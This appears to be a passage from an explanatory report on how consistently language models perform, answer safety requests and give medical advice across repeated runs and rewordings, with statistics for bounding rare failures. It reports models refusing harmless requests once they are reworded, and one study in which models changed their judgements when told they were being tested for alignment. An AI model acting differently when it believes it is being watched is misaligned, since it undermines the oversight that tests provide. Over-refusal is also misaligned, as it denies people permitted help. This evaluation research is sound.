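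For a single model, Wang assumes that the item success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters m and 1 − m, which puts most items near 0 or 1 and fits the data well. Under this assumption, half of the total variance is within items. A model that scores 80% has a variance of 0.08 between items and 0.08 within them, so two runs disagree on 16% of the items, halfway between A and B. On a 1,000-item benchmark, about 160 items flip between two runs, while the score has a standard error of only 0.9 points.

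Temperature changes how the total noise in a score divides between prediction noise and data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a score more repeatable without making it a better estimate of accuracy on new questions. The beta assumption fits poorly when a model is close to guessing on a multiple-choice test.

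Wang counts prompt formatting as another possible source of prediction noise, but the main results come from repeated answers to the same prompt, and only on tests with right and wrong answers. Rewording may cause a larger or smaller share of the variation.

### Repeated and reworded tasks for agents

An agent can go wrong in more places than a model answering an exam question, because it carries out a task in many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, where an agent searches the web, reads files and runs code to answer a question, and 26 from τ-bench, where it handles requests from simulated airline customers. They left out 24 other airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors.

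The researchers, all at Princeton, ran every task five times to measure consistency and also wrote five paraphrases of each. They set the temperature to zero for the models that allowed it. Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = (1/n) Σ (2p(i) − 1)²

where p(i) is the success rate on task i over repeated runs. Model A's success rates are all 1 or 0, so every term equals 1 and its consistency is 1.0. For model B, every term is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², which gives 0.36. The measure equals 1 minus twice the share of tasks on which two runs disagree, so a model that follows Wang's beta assumption and averages 80% would get 0.68.

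Those values require the true success rates. With only five runs per task, some estimated rates land closer to 0 or 1 than the true ones, which raises the measured consistency. Model B would get about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeded on half of its runs at every task would get 0.2 instead of 0. The published scores may therefore be too high for inconsistent agents. (The version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 also corrects an error in how an earlier preprint stated the calculation.)

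Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models they tested. Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions on each run, but in a different order. The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts success. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

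The trend may understate progress in consistency. Users couldn't set the temperature for reasoning models, which make up a large share of the newer releases, so these models ran with their providers' default settings and probably with more random sampling. The τ-bench results rest on so few tasks that each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might have produced different results.

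Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. The consistency measure could also favour weak models, because an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect 1.0. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, and the researchers think this is because the models kept failing them. When the researchers combined all their reliability measures, larger models did better on average.

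The measure of prompt robustness divides an agent's average accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. Scores varied widely between models, and most of the newest ones improved modestly. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. In τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few possible database operations, whereas in GAIA a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different web search.

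This measure compares averages, so flips can cancel out. An agent that fails ten tasks it had passed and passes ten it had failed still gets a perfect 1. A low ratio may also reflect the paraphrases themselves, which GPT-4o wrote to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Rabanser and colleagues describe a filter for stray formatting and very short texts, but no check that the paraphrases kept the meaning.

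Newer models look steadier on a much simpler task. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of game tokens and a gamble with an equal chance of winning 20 or nothing. They varied the guaranteed amount from 5 to 15, asked about each amount 50 times, and estimated the amount at which a model would be indifferent between the two options. Across 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, this estimate generally varied less in later generations, both between runs and between ways of asking.

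In a separate comparison of four recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly varied, but Claude Opus 5 did. Its estimate had a standard deviation of 0.31 game tokens over repeated runs, compared with at most 0.034 for the others. The estimate also changed by 1.46 when the researchers presented all the amounts together instead of one at a time. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the others, but its figures contradict this.

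Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the gamble's expected value, which is ten game tokens regardless of how the question is worded. Few GAIA tasks can be solved with one short calculation, so models can become very steady on this choice and still be inconsistent as agents.

### What a stable average supports

If a shop's model makes the right refund decision on 95% of test messages across many runs and wordings, the shop has good evidence of the model's average accuracy on similar messages. It can use this to estimate how many mistakes to expect each week and how many employees it needs to correct them. It does not have good evidence of how the model behaves in rare cases.

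The shop also can't tell from the average which customers will get a wrong decision. If the model behaves like A, it fails on the same cases every time, and the shop can look for them and send them to an employee. If it behaves like B, any customer can get a wrong decision. With a 95% success rate on every case, two customers in identical circumstances would get different decisions 9.5% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues warn that such differences could damage a company's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

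If the shop runs each case five times and follows the majority, a model like B, with an 80% success rate on each case, makes the correct decision 94% of the time, while a model like A stays at 80%. Testers can tell which kind of model they have by reporting how many items it gets right on every run and how many it gets right at least once. Over five runs, both figures are 80% for A, but for B they are 33% and almost 100%. Faghih and colleagues make the same comparison across wordings and call the difference the reliability gap.

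Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful if a person reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

A user who relies on a single answer needs to know the success rate for that question. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together learns little from an average of 80%, because the success rate on their question could be close to 0% or 100%. They also can't assume that their wording won't affect whether the answer is correct, as Hua and colleagues showed with a human-marked sample.

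The user could ask the question five times in different wordings. If the model says yes to some and no to others, at least one answer is wrong, and the user knows to ask a pharmacist. Five matching answers are harder to interpret. If the model behaves like B and its errors are independent across wordings, matching answers are wrong only about once in a thousand times. If it behaves like A and gives the same answer whatever the wording, they are wrong one time in five.

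## How refusals and other safety behaviour vary

Most of the experiments so far used questions with a right answer. Safety tests measure other behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime, gives dangerous medical advice or flatters the user. Like accuracy, a refusal rate is an average, so it can stay the same while individual decisions change. A model may refuse a request one day and comply with the identical request the next, or it may refuse one wording and comply with another. Testing for one of these problems does not reveal the other.

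### Repeating the same harmful request

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen counted a flip if a request's labels were not all the same.

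| Model | Answers that were refusals | Requests with a flip, all 20 settings | Requests with a flip, temperature 0 | Requests with a flip, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

A model's refusal rate is a poor predictor of its flip rate. Gemma and Llama refused almost equally often, but Llama flipped on about 50% more requests. Qwen 3 refused far more often than the others and still had the highest flip rate. This can happen because one partial answer among 19 refusals counts as a flip, and Qwen 3's few non-refusals were spread over many requests.

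For the same reason, the flip rate rises with the number of runs, and 27% is not the chance that two runs disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often one answer had the same label as the majority. With the temperature fixed, it matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. (Each answer helps to form the majority it is compared with, so these figures are slightly flattering.)

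Many flips were between refusing and helping partially, and these may matter little. If partial help counts as a refusal, the average flip rate across the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. So on about one request in nine, a model complied fully in some of the 20 runs but not all.

Raising the temperature caused more flips but did not make the models more compliant on average. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the answers became less coherent and therefore less useful. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) also found that a small model, OLMo 3 7B, gave unsafe answers at broadly the same rate at temperatures up to 1. A developer who checked only such average rates would miss the increase in flips.

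### Copyright requests and inconsistent judges

The frequency of flips varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking, 20% of those about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm.

Together, these figures imply about 132 unstable requests, but the highest total Larsen reports for any model is about 125, so the sorting may have counted some requests twice. The gap between copyright and the other categories is much too large to be explained by double counting. If a user asks for the lyrics of a song, a model might refuse, summarise them or quote a few lines, and it isn't obvious which of these does any harm. Both the model and the judge have to make a distinction that their developers may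 never have defined clearly.

A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, helps estimate how much of the flip rate comes from judging errors. It labelled the answers from two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. Most answers are refusals, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that fall may come from discarding real borderline behaviour along with the judges' errors.

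Claude, the judge, also sometimes labelled identical answers differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 produced the same text in all five runs for 154 requests, but Claude's labels varied for nine of them. The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips. If Claude was equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would have caused about 51. The same check on Llama found one case in 643, so the inconsistency depends heavily on the answers being judged. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature, which makes its scoring partly random.

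Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, ran a similar check with the judge at temperature zero and found no flips. They sent 370 harmful requests five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, also at temperature zero. DeepSeek's text differed in 98% of the repeats, as we would expect from rounding on the server, but the verdict on whether the answer was unsafe never changed. Their judge gave a yes-or-no verdict, which is harder to flip than Larsen's three labels. Flips at temperature zero therefore seem to come partly from the scoring scheme, and they may be less common in larger models.

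Differences between repeated runs can change the result of a safety comparison. Latif and colleagues tested whether extra training made a small reasoning model safer. They ran the same models twice with greedy decoding and the same recorded settings. One training method appeared to raise the rate of unsafe answers by 3 points in the first run and to lower it by 5.5 points in the second. With eight sampled answers per request instead of one, the difference shrank to 0.2 points.

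### Rewording harmful and harmless requests

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues wrote each of the 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. Five models answered all of them at temperature zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer gave usable help with the harmful aim. The researchers also reworded 250 harmless requests that sound risky, to see whether models would start refusing them.

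| Model | Unsafe answers, original wording | Unsafe answers, English paraphrase | Harmful requests safe at first but unsafe in another wording | Harmless requests answered at first but refused in another wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
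| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

The English paraphrase changed the average by less than two points for every model except DeepSeek-V3, which became safer. No single wording was the most dangerous for all five models. Six of the 20 comparisons between a new wording and the original were statistically significant, and five of those showed fewer unsafe answers. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 answers went from safe to unsafe and two went from unsafe to safe.

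Yet between 5% and 13% of all 370 requests were answered safely when tested in the original wording but unsafely in at least one of the others. This can happen even when the average rate of unsafe answers stays steady or falls. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate roughly halved in three of the four new wordings, but its remaining failures included many requests that it had handled safely in the original.

This measure can only grow as testers add wordings, so it isn't the failure rate a user would experience. If failures had been independent across wordings, between 26% and 58% of the requests would have produced at least one unsafe answer. The actual range was 12% to 28%, so some requests produced unsafe answers under several wordings.

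Scoring errors may account for part of the increase. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of safe answers as unsafe, independently each time, four extra wordings would make about 4% of requests look newly unsafe. Repeating the original request does not test for this, because the judge then sees nearly the same answer every time. A person who marked 185 of the answers agreed closely with the judge (kappa = 0.86). But a second LLM judge disagreed with the first on about 5% of a sample of 250, which is enough to matter for an effect of this size.

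Some of the rewritten requests may also have lost their original meaning. The judge rated the harmful intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures, but in only 82% of the indirect questions, some of which had become abstract. Excluding the requests whose intent had changed hardly altered the results. A bigger limitation for anyone interested in ordinary customers is that only one of the four new forms is an English paraphrase, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how many requests that form alone made unsafe.

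Rewording made models refuse harmless requests about as often as it made them comply with harmful ones. The harmless and harmful requests cover different topics, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern looks more like general inconsistency than a particular weakness in the safeguards. In practice, a shop could see more of the refusals than the harmful compliance, since few of its customers ask for anything harmful.

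Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied only harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 requests, leaving about 10,000 prompts after filtering. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of these. For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, and calculated how differently it processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones. The difference exceeded their threshold for 41% of Mistral's refusals and 0.4% of Qwen's.

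The two models evidently refused different kinds of prompt, although their refusal rates were the same. It is less clear that Mistral contradicted itself a hundred times as often, because the score combines differences in the model's internal representations and word probabilities rather than counting how many paraphrases of one request received opposite decisions. The program that labelled refusals also looked for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", so it could mistake an apologetic but helpful answer for a refusal.

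People who try to defeat a model's safeguards can cause far higher failure rates than ordinary rewording does, so none of these figures is an upper limit.

### Rewording medical questions

A model can also do harm when refusal is not at issue, for instance by changing its medical advice. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) concludes that minor rewording can alter clinical advice and that targeted changes can produce harmful outputs, but the measured effect is much milder than that suggests. Alkaeed gave five models 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark, first unchanged, then with medical terms replaced, then with the sentences restructured. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% with replaced terms and to 93–95% with restructured sentences.

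On 100 questions, a fall from 99% to 94% is only about two standard errors, although all five models' scores fell. Alkaeed reports no repeated runs of the unchanged questions, so random variation could account for some of the fall. Some replacements also changed the meaning. In one example, "auscultation" (listening to a patient's chest) becomes "stethoscope". The models were old or small, including GPT-3.5 and two from a family that predates chatbots. The count of valid responses also doesn't show how many of the invalid ones would have caused harm.

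Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, ran a much larger test that included the missing comparison. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about medical treatments, one framed positively and the other negatively, such as whether a treatment is safe or dangerous. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions in each pair using the same summaries of clinical trials. A judge then recorded each answer's conclusion about what the evidence showed. The two conclusions should agree, since they are based on the same evidence.

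The models' answers to the positive and reversed questions agreed in 72.0% of the pairs. In the baseline, where the models answered the positive question twice, their answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Reversing the frame therefore raised disagreement by about four percentage points, from 24% to 28%. Without the baseline, a researcher would have attributed the full 28% to the wording.

The models ran at their default temperatures, which probably explains much of the disagreement between repeats. The judge could also label the direction of the evidence "uncertain" or "same", and a switch between the two may make little difference to a patient.

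*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models with physicians, describes a patient's message that was rewritten to sound more uncertain. It reports that all five models' answers on whether the patient needed clinical resources changed from no to yes after the rewrite, while most of the physicians gave the same answer both times. Researchers choose such examples because they are striking, so this one shows that models can shift together, but not how often they do.

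Frontier models look steadier in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two defensible options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times at temperature 1. The typical model made the same choice at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The cases were hard enough that a panel of 25 physicians was closely divided on about half of them.

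Chandak and colleagues report that six of the models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, made the same choice all ten times in at least three quarters of the cases, even though sampling at temperature 1 allows answers to vary. These were repeated queries about the same case, so the results don't show whether a paraphrase would have changed the choice.

Consistency also has a drawback here. When physicians disagree, different patients get different advice, but one model used in many hospitals would give all of them the same debatable recommendation.

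### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Researchers know much less about behaviour such as honesty, where a judge must decide what the model was trying to do. In mid-2026, a five-day training project tested 14 models, from older Llama models to frontier ones, for honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, ranging from typos to changes in tone and framing. The team ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

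A prompt variation that made one model look worse often made another look better, and an effect found in one test usually did not appear in the others. Larger departures from the original wording did not have larger effects, and more capable models were not clearly more consistent.

Sycophancy gave the clearest result. For almost all the models, rewording the prompt changed the sycophancy score more than repeating it did. Presenting the request as hypothetical fairly consistently made models more sycophantic. This effect was largest in the less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. A hypothetical question is arguably a different question, so the effect may not be prompt sensitivity.

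The project was too small to settle much. It used seven base prompts (two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy), and a different seven might have given different results. Many scores were also close to the top or bottom of the scale, where changes are harder to detect. The team acknowledged both problems.

A related experiment shows a risk in comparing prompts that differ by even one sentence. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), 20 models judged the use of force in military scenarios. The probability of success was the largest influence on 17 of them. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, civilian casualties became the largest influence on 12.

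That sentence adds information, so it changes the prompt's meaning. But a paraphrase might unintentionally sound more like a test than the original, and that could change the model's behaviour. This sensitivity also means that good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how the model will behave for customers.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

In all these studies, a judge or a program scored the answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer with 12 versions of the instructions, all using the same definition of harm. The versions differed in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim analysis, whether they told the judge it was an expert, and how they were worded.

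For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's instructions. Most of that gap came from phrasing alone. Among three versions with the same structure and the same approach to the judge's role, the share varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. These differences are larger than any change in the average that Zhou and colleagues produced by rewording the requests. A company could rewrite its judge's instructions between two releases and report a large improvement in safety without having changed the model.

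The effect was much smaller for GPT-4.1, whose share varied by 2.1 points. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under all 12 versions, so a large difference between models can persist when the instructions change. Models in the middle of the ranking often swapped places. For example, GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some versions and less safe under others.

Copyright was again the main source of disagreement. The harmful share for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category and none for harassment. Larsen also used requests from HarmBench, so the same ambiguous requests probably inflate the variation in both studies. Removing them would make the models and judges look considerably steadier, but the problem would remain for serious harms. For chemical and biological requests, the share varied by 4.3 points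 around an average of only 5.5%, so one version of the instructions could give about twice the rate of another.

Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so it is unclear which of the 12 versions was most accurate. One phrasing in each group tended to give the highest rates, and Zhang suggests that this phrasing made the judge stricter. A stricter judge may correctly flag answers that are vague but usable, or it may wrongly label harmless text as dangerous.

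Classifiers trained to judge safety have a similar weakness. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a model that gives an answer a safety score between 0 and 1, on refusals in different words. The average score for each wording was between 0.96 and 0.99, but on some requests, replacing the standard refusal with another one changed the score by more than 0.9. A model could therefore fail a safety test because it politely suggested changing the subject instead of giving a stock apology.

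### How far the accuracy findings carry over

As with accuracy, a steady average refusal rate can hide many flips between refusing and complying. Hua and colleagues' warning about scoring applies even more strongly to safety tests than to exam questions, because a safety test has no answer key and the judge also has to decide what counts as harm.

A flip between refusing and answering has different consequences from a flip on an exam question. If a rewording makes a model get one exam question wrong and another right, the user is about as well served as before. But refusing an extra harmless question does not make up for answering a dangerous one. Two models with the same refusal rate may therefore differ greatly in how much harm they do, and a single figure that counts both kinds of refusal flip can make them look equal.

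The size of the effect on current frontier models remains uncertain. The best evidence on repetition comes from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the newest models in Zhou and colleagues' rewording experiment date from 2025. Latif and colleagues found that three large commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of harmful requests, a far lower rate than most of the small open-weight models they tested. But they collected only one answer to each request in that comparison, so it can't show whether the models always fail on the same few requests or occasionally fail on many. The second possibility is worth checking because Qwen 3 refused often but also flipped often.

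The clinical dilemmas give some reason to expect that frontier models respond more consistently when a prompt is repeated, but choosing between two acceptable treatments differs from deciding whether to refuse. A direct test would send current models several hundred harmful and harmless requests, each in several ordinary English wordings, repeat each wording many times, and have people mark a sample of the answers.

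## What sample testing can show about rare failures

Suppose a shop tests its model on 10,000 conversations and finds no refunds that violate its policy. Such refunds may still happen, because a sample can easily miss a rare failure. But the result puts an upper limit on how common they are.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a conversation contains a refund against policy. If the n test conversations are independent, the probability that none of them contains one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

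(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests of this size would show no failures.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in 100 million uses |
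|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 100 |

To support the claim that its model breaks the refund policy in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, the shop therefore needs to test about 300,000 conversations and find no failures. If one conversation fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the shop needs about 470,000 conversations in total, with no second failure.

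Drug researchers apply the same rule to side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators also use the limit to assign a frequency to such side effects, which can make them look more common than they are. The last column of the table could likewise overstate failures, since the true number could be zero.

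*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. For a language model, the thoroughness of the search depends largely on the judge. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would raise 3,000 false alarms in a test of three million, and people would have to check them all before concluding that the test found no failures.

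### Why repeating prompts does not replace new ones

Models sometimes refuse a request on one run and comply on the next, so testers have good reason to repeat their prompts. But 100 prompts run 100 times each don't count as 10,000 independent tests. Suppose one customer message in 1,000 triggers a wrong refund every time. A random sample of 100 messages has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, however many times testers run each one. If no failures appear, the rule of three applies to the 100 messages, so up to 3% of all messages could still fail every time.

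Running 10,000 different messages once each gives the 0.03% limit, as long as the shop draws the messages at random from those its customers will send. The limit holds whether the failures come from a few messages or are spread over many, and however sensitive the model is to wording.

### The argument about life-critical software

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

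Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of no failure in the next t hours, after t₀ hours without one, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Similarly, after 10,000 conversations without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also be free of failures, but only a 9% chance that the next 100,000 will be. The same starting point gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, where t₀ is the number of hours or conversations without a failure. This matches the rule of three.

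Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect. A flight-control program receives inputs at a fixed pace, whereas a company can send test messages to many copies of a model at once. At an assumed 100 answers a second, 300,000 conversations of one answer each would take 50 minutes, and three million about eight hours. Three billion, enough for an upper limit of one in a billion on the failure rate, would take almost a year. Butler and Finelli allowed for this kind of exception, calculating that a system that receives one input a month in use but can be tested on ten a second would need only 16 days of testing to reach the aircraft standard.

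Testing can therefore feasibly check the shop's refund claim. It may not be feasible for a claim strict enough to cover billions of dangerous requests, or for claims about agents whose tasks take hours. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test set-up and the program that checks the answers become more important in such tests. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, though others had credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can collect.

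### What can supplement testing

Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will normally carry, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity, because specific and non-obvious combinations of events cause its failures. Prompt sensitivity is an extreme case of this problem. A model that handles a long, angry complaint correctly may still mishandle a short, polite one.

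A developer's record is another source of evidence. If n earlier products built in the same way all met the requirement, and we have no other reason for confidence, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product won't meet the requirement. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

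Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Voting works best when the versions fail independently. If three such versions each failed on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are difficult for everyone. Language models that learned from similar text may well share weaknesses too, so a company that adds a second model as a check would have to measure how often both fail on the same input.

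Proofs avoid the need for millions of tests, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its environment, and that description may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini thought combining a proof, a good record and a long test without failures would justify somewhat more confidence than any one of them, though still much less than the aircraft standard requires.

Their most practical suggestion is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance that barred a plant's designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection. Similarly, a shop's payment system could reject any refund larger than the customer's original payment, whatever the model writes. It would then matter much less how often the model tries to refund too much.

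### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The rule of three uses only a count of failures. Jones and colleagues instead use elicitation probabilities to forecast how high the largest one will be when the model receives many more queries.

The first step is to measure the elicitation probability of every query in a test set and sort the results. With 1,000 queries, the highest value estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 reaches. The forecaster wants to know the level that one query in 100,000 reaches, but the test set is too small to show it.

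The second step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. A probability of 0.0001, for example, has a score of −2.22. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test set gives a and b.

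The last step extends the line. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S(ψ(n)) = 1/n, and so

−ln n = a × ψ(n) + b

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). The paper has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, which appears to be a sign error because ln n − b does not follow from the preceding line.

As an invented example, suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 0.000001 for the top query in 100 and 0.0001 for the top query in 1,000. Then a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5.

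| Queries (n) | Score ψ(n) | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

The first two rows come from the test and the last two are forecasts. No query in the test had more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, but among 100,000 queries we should expect one with about a 1.7% chance. As a check, the corrected formula gives 0.0001 for n = 1,000, while the printed version gives 0.99.

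The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums and minimums. For a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample tends towards one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line straight. They support this choice with an analogy to the regular way a model's loss falls during training, but they don't prove that elicitation probabilities must follow this pattern.

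Evaluators can use the forecast levels to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be, what share of queries will exceed a threshold (such as a 50% chance of a harmful answer), and how likely it is that at least one answer will be harmful. This last probability can be high even if every query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 63%.

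### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each) were to answer with one specific harmful sentence. They then made forecasts from small random samples of the data and compared the forecasts with the rest.

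Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were that accurate.

The remaining forecasts could be far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The average error was 0.68 orders of magnitude smaller with 1,000 test queries than with 100.

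The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts can't serve as upper limits with 95% confidence, which should be too low no more than 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

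The probability of one specific sentence also understates the risk, since a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. They forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query among up to 10,000, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were most useful when no query in the test set reached an elicitation probability of 50% but one in the deployment did. They predicted this 75% of the time.

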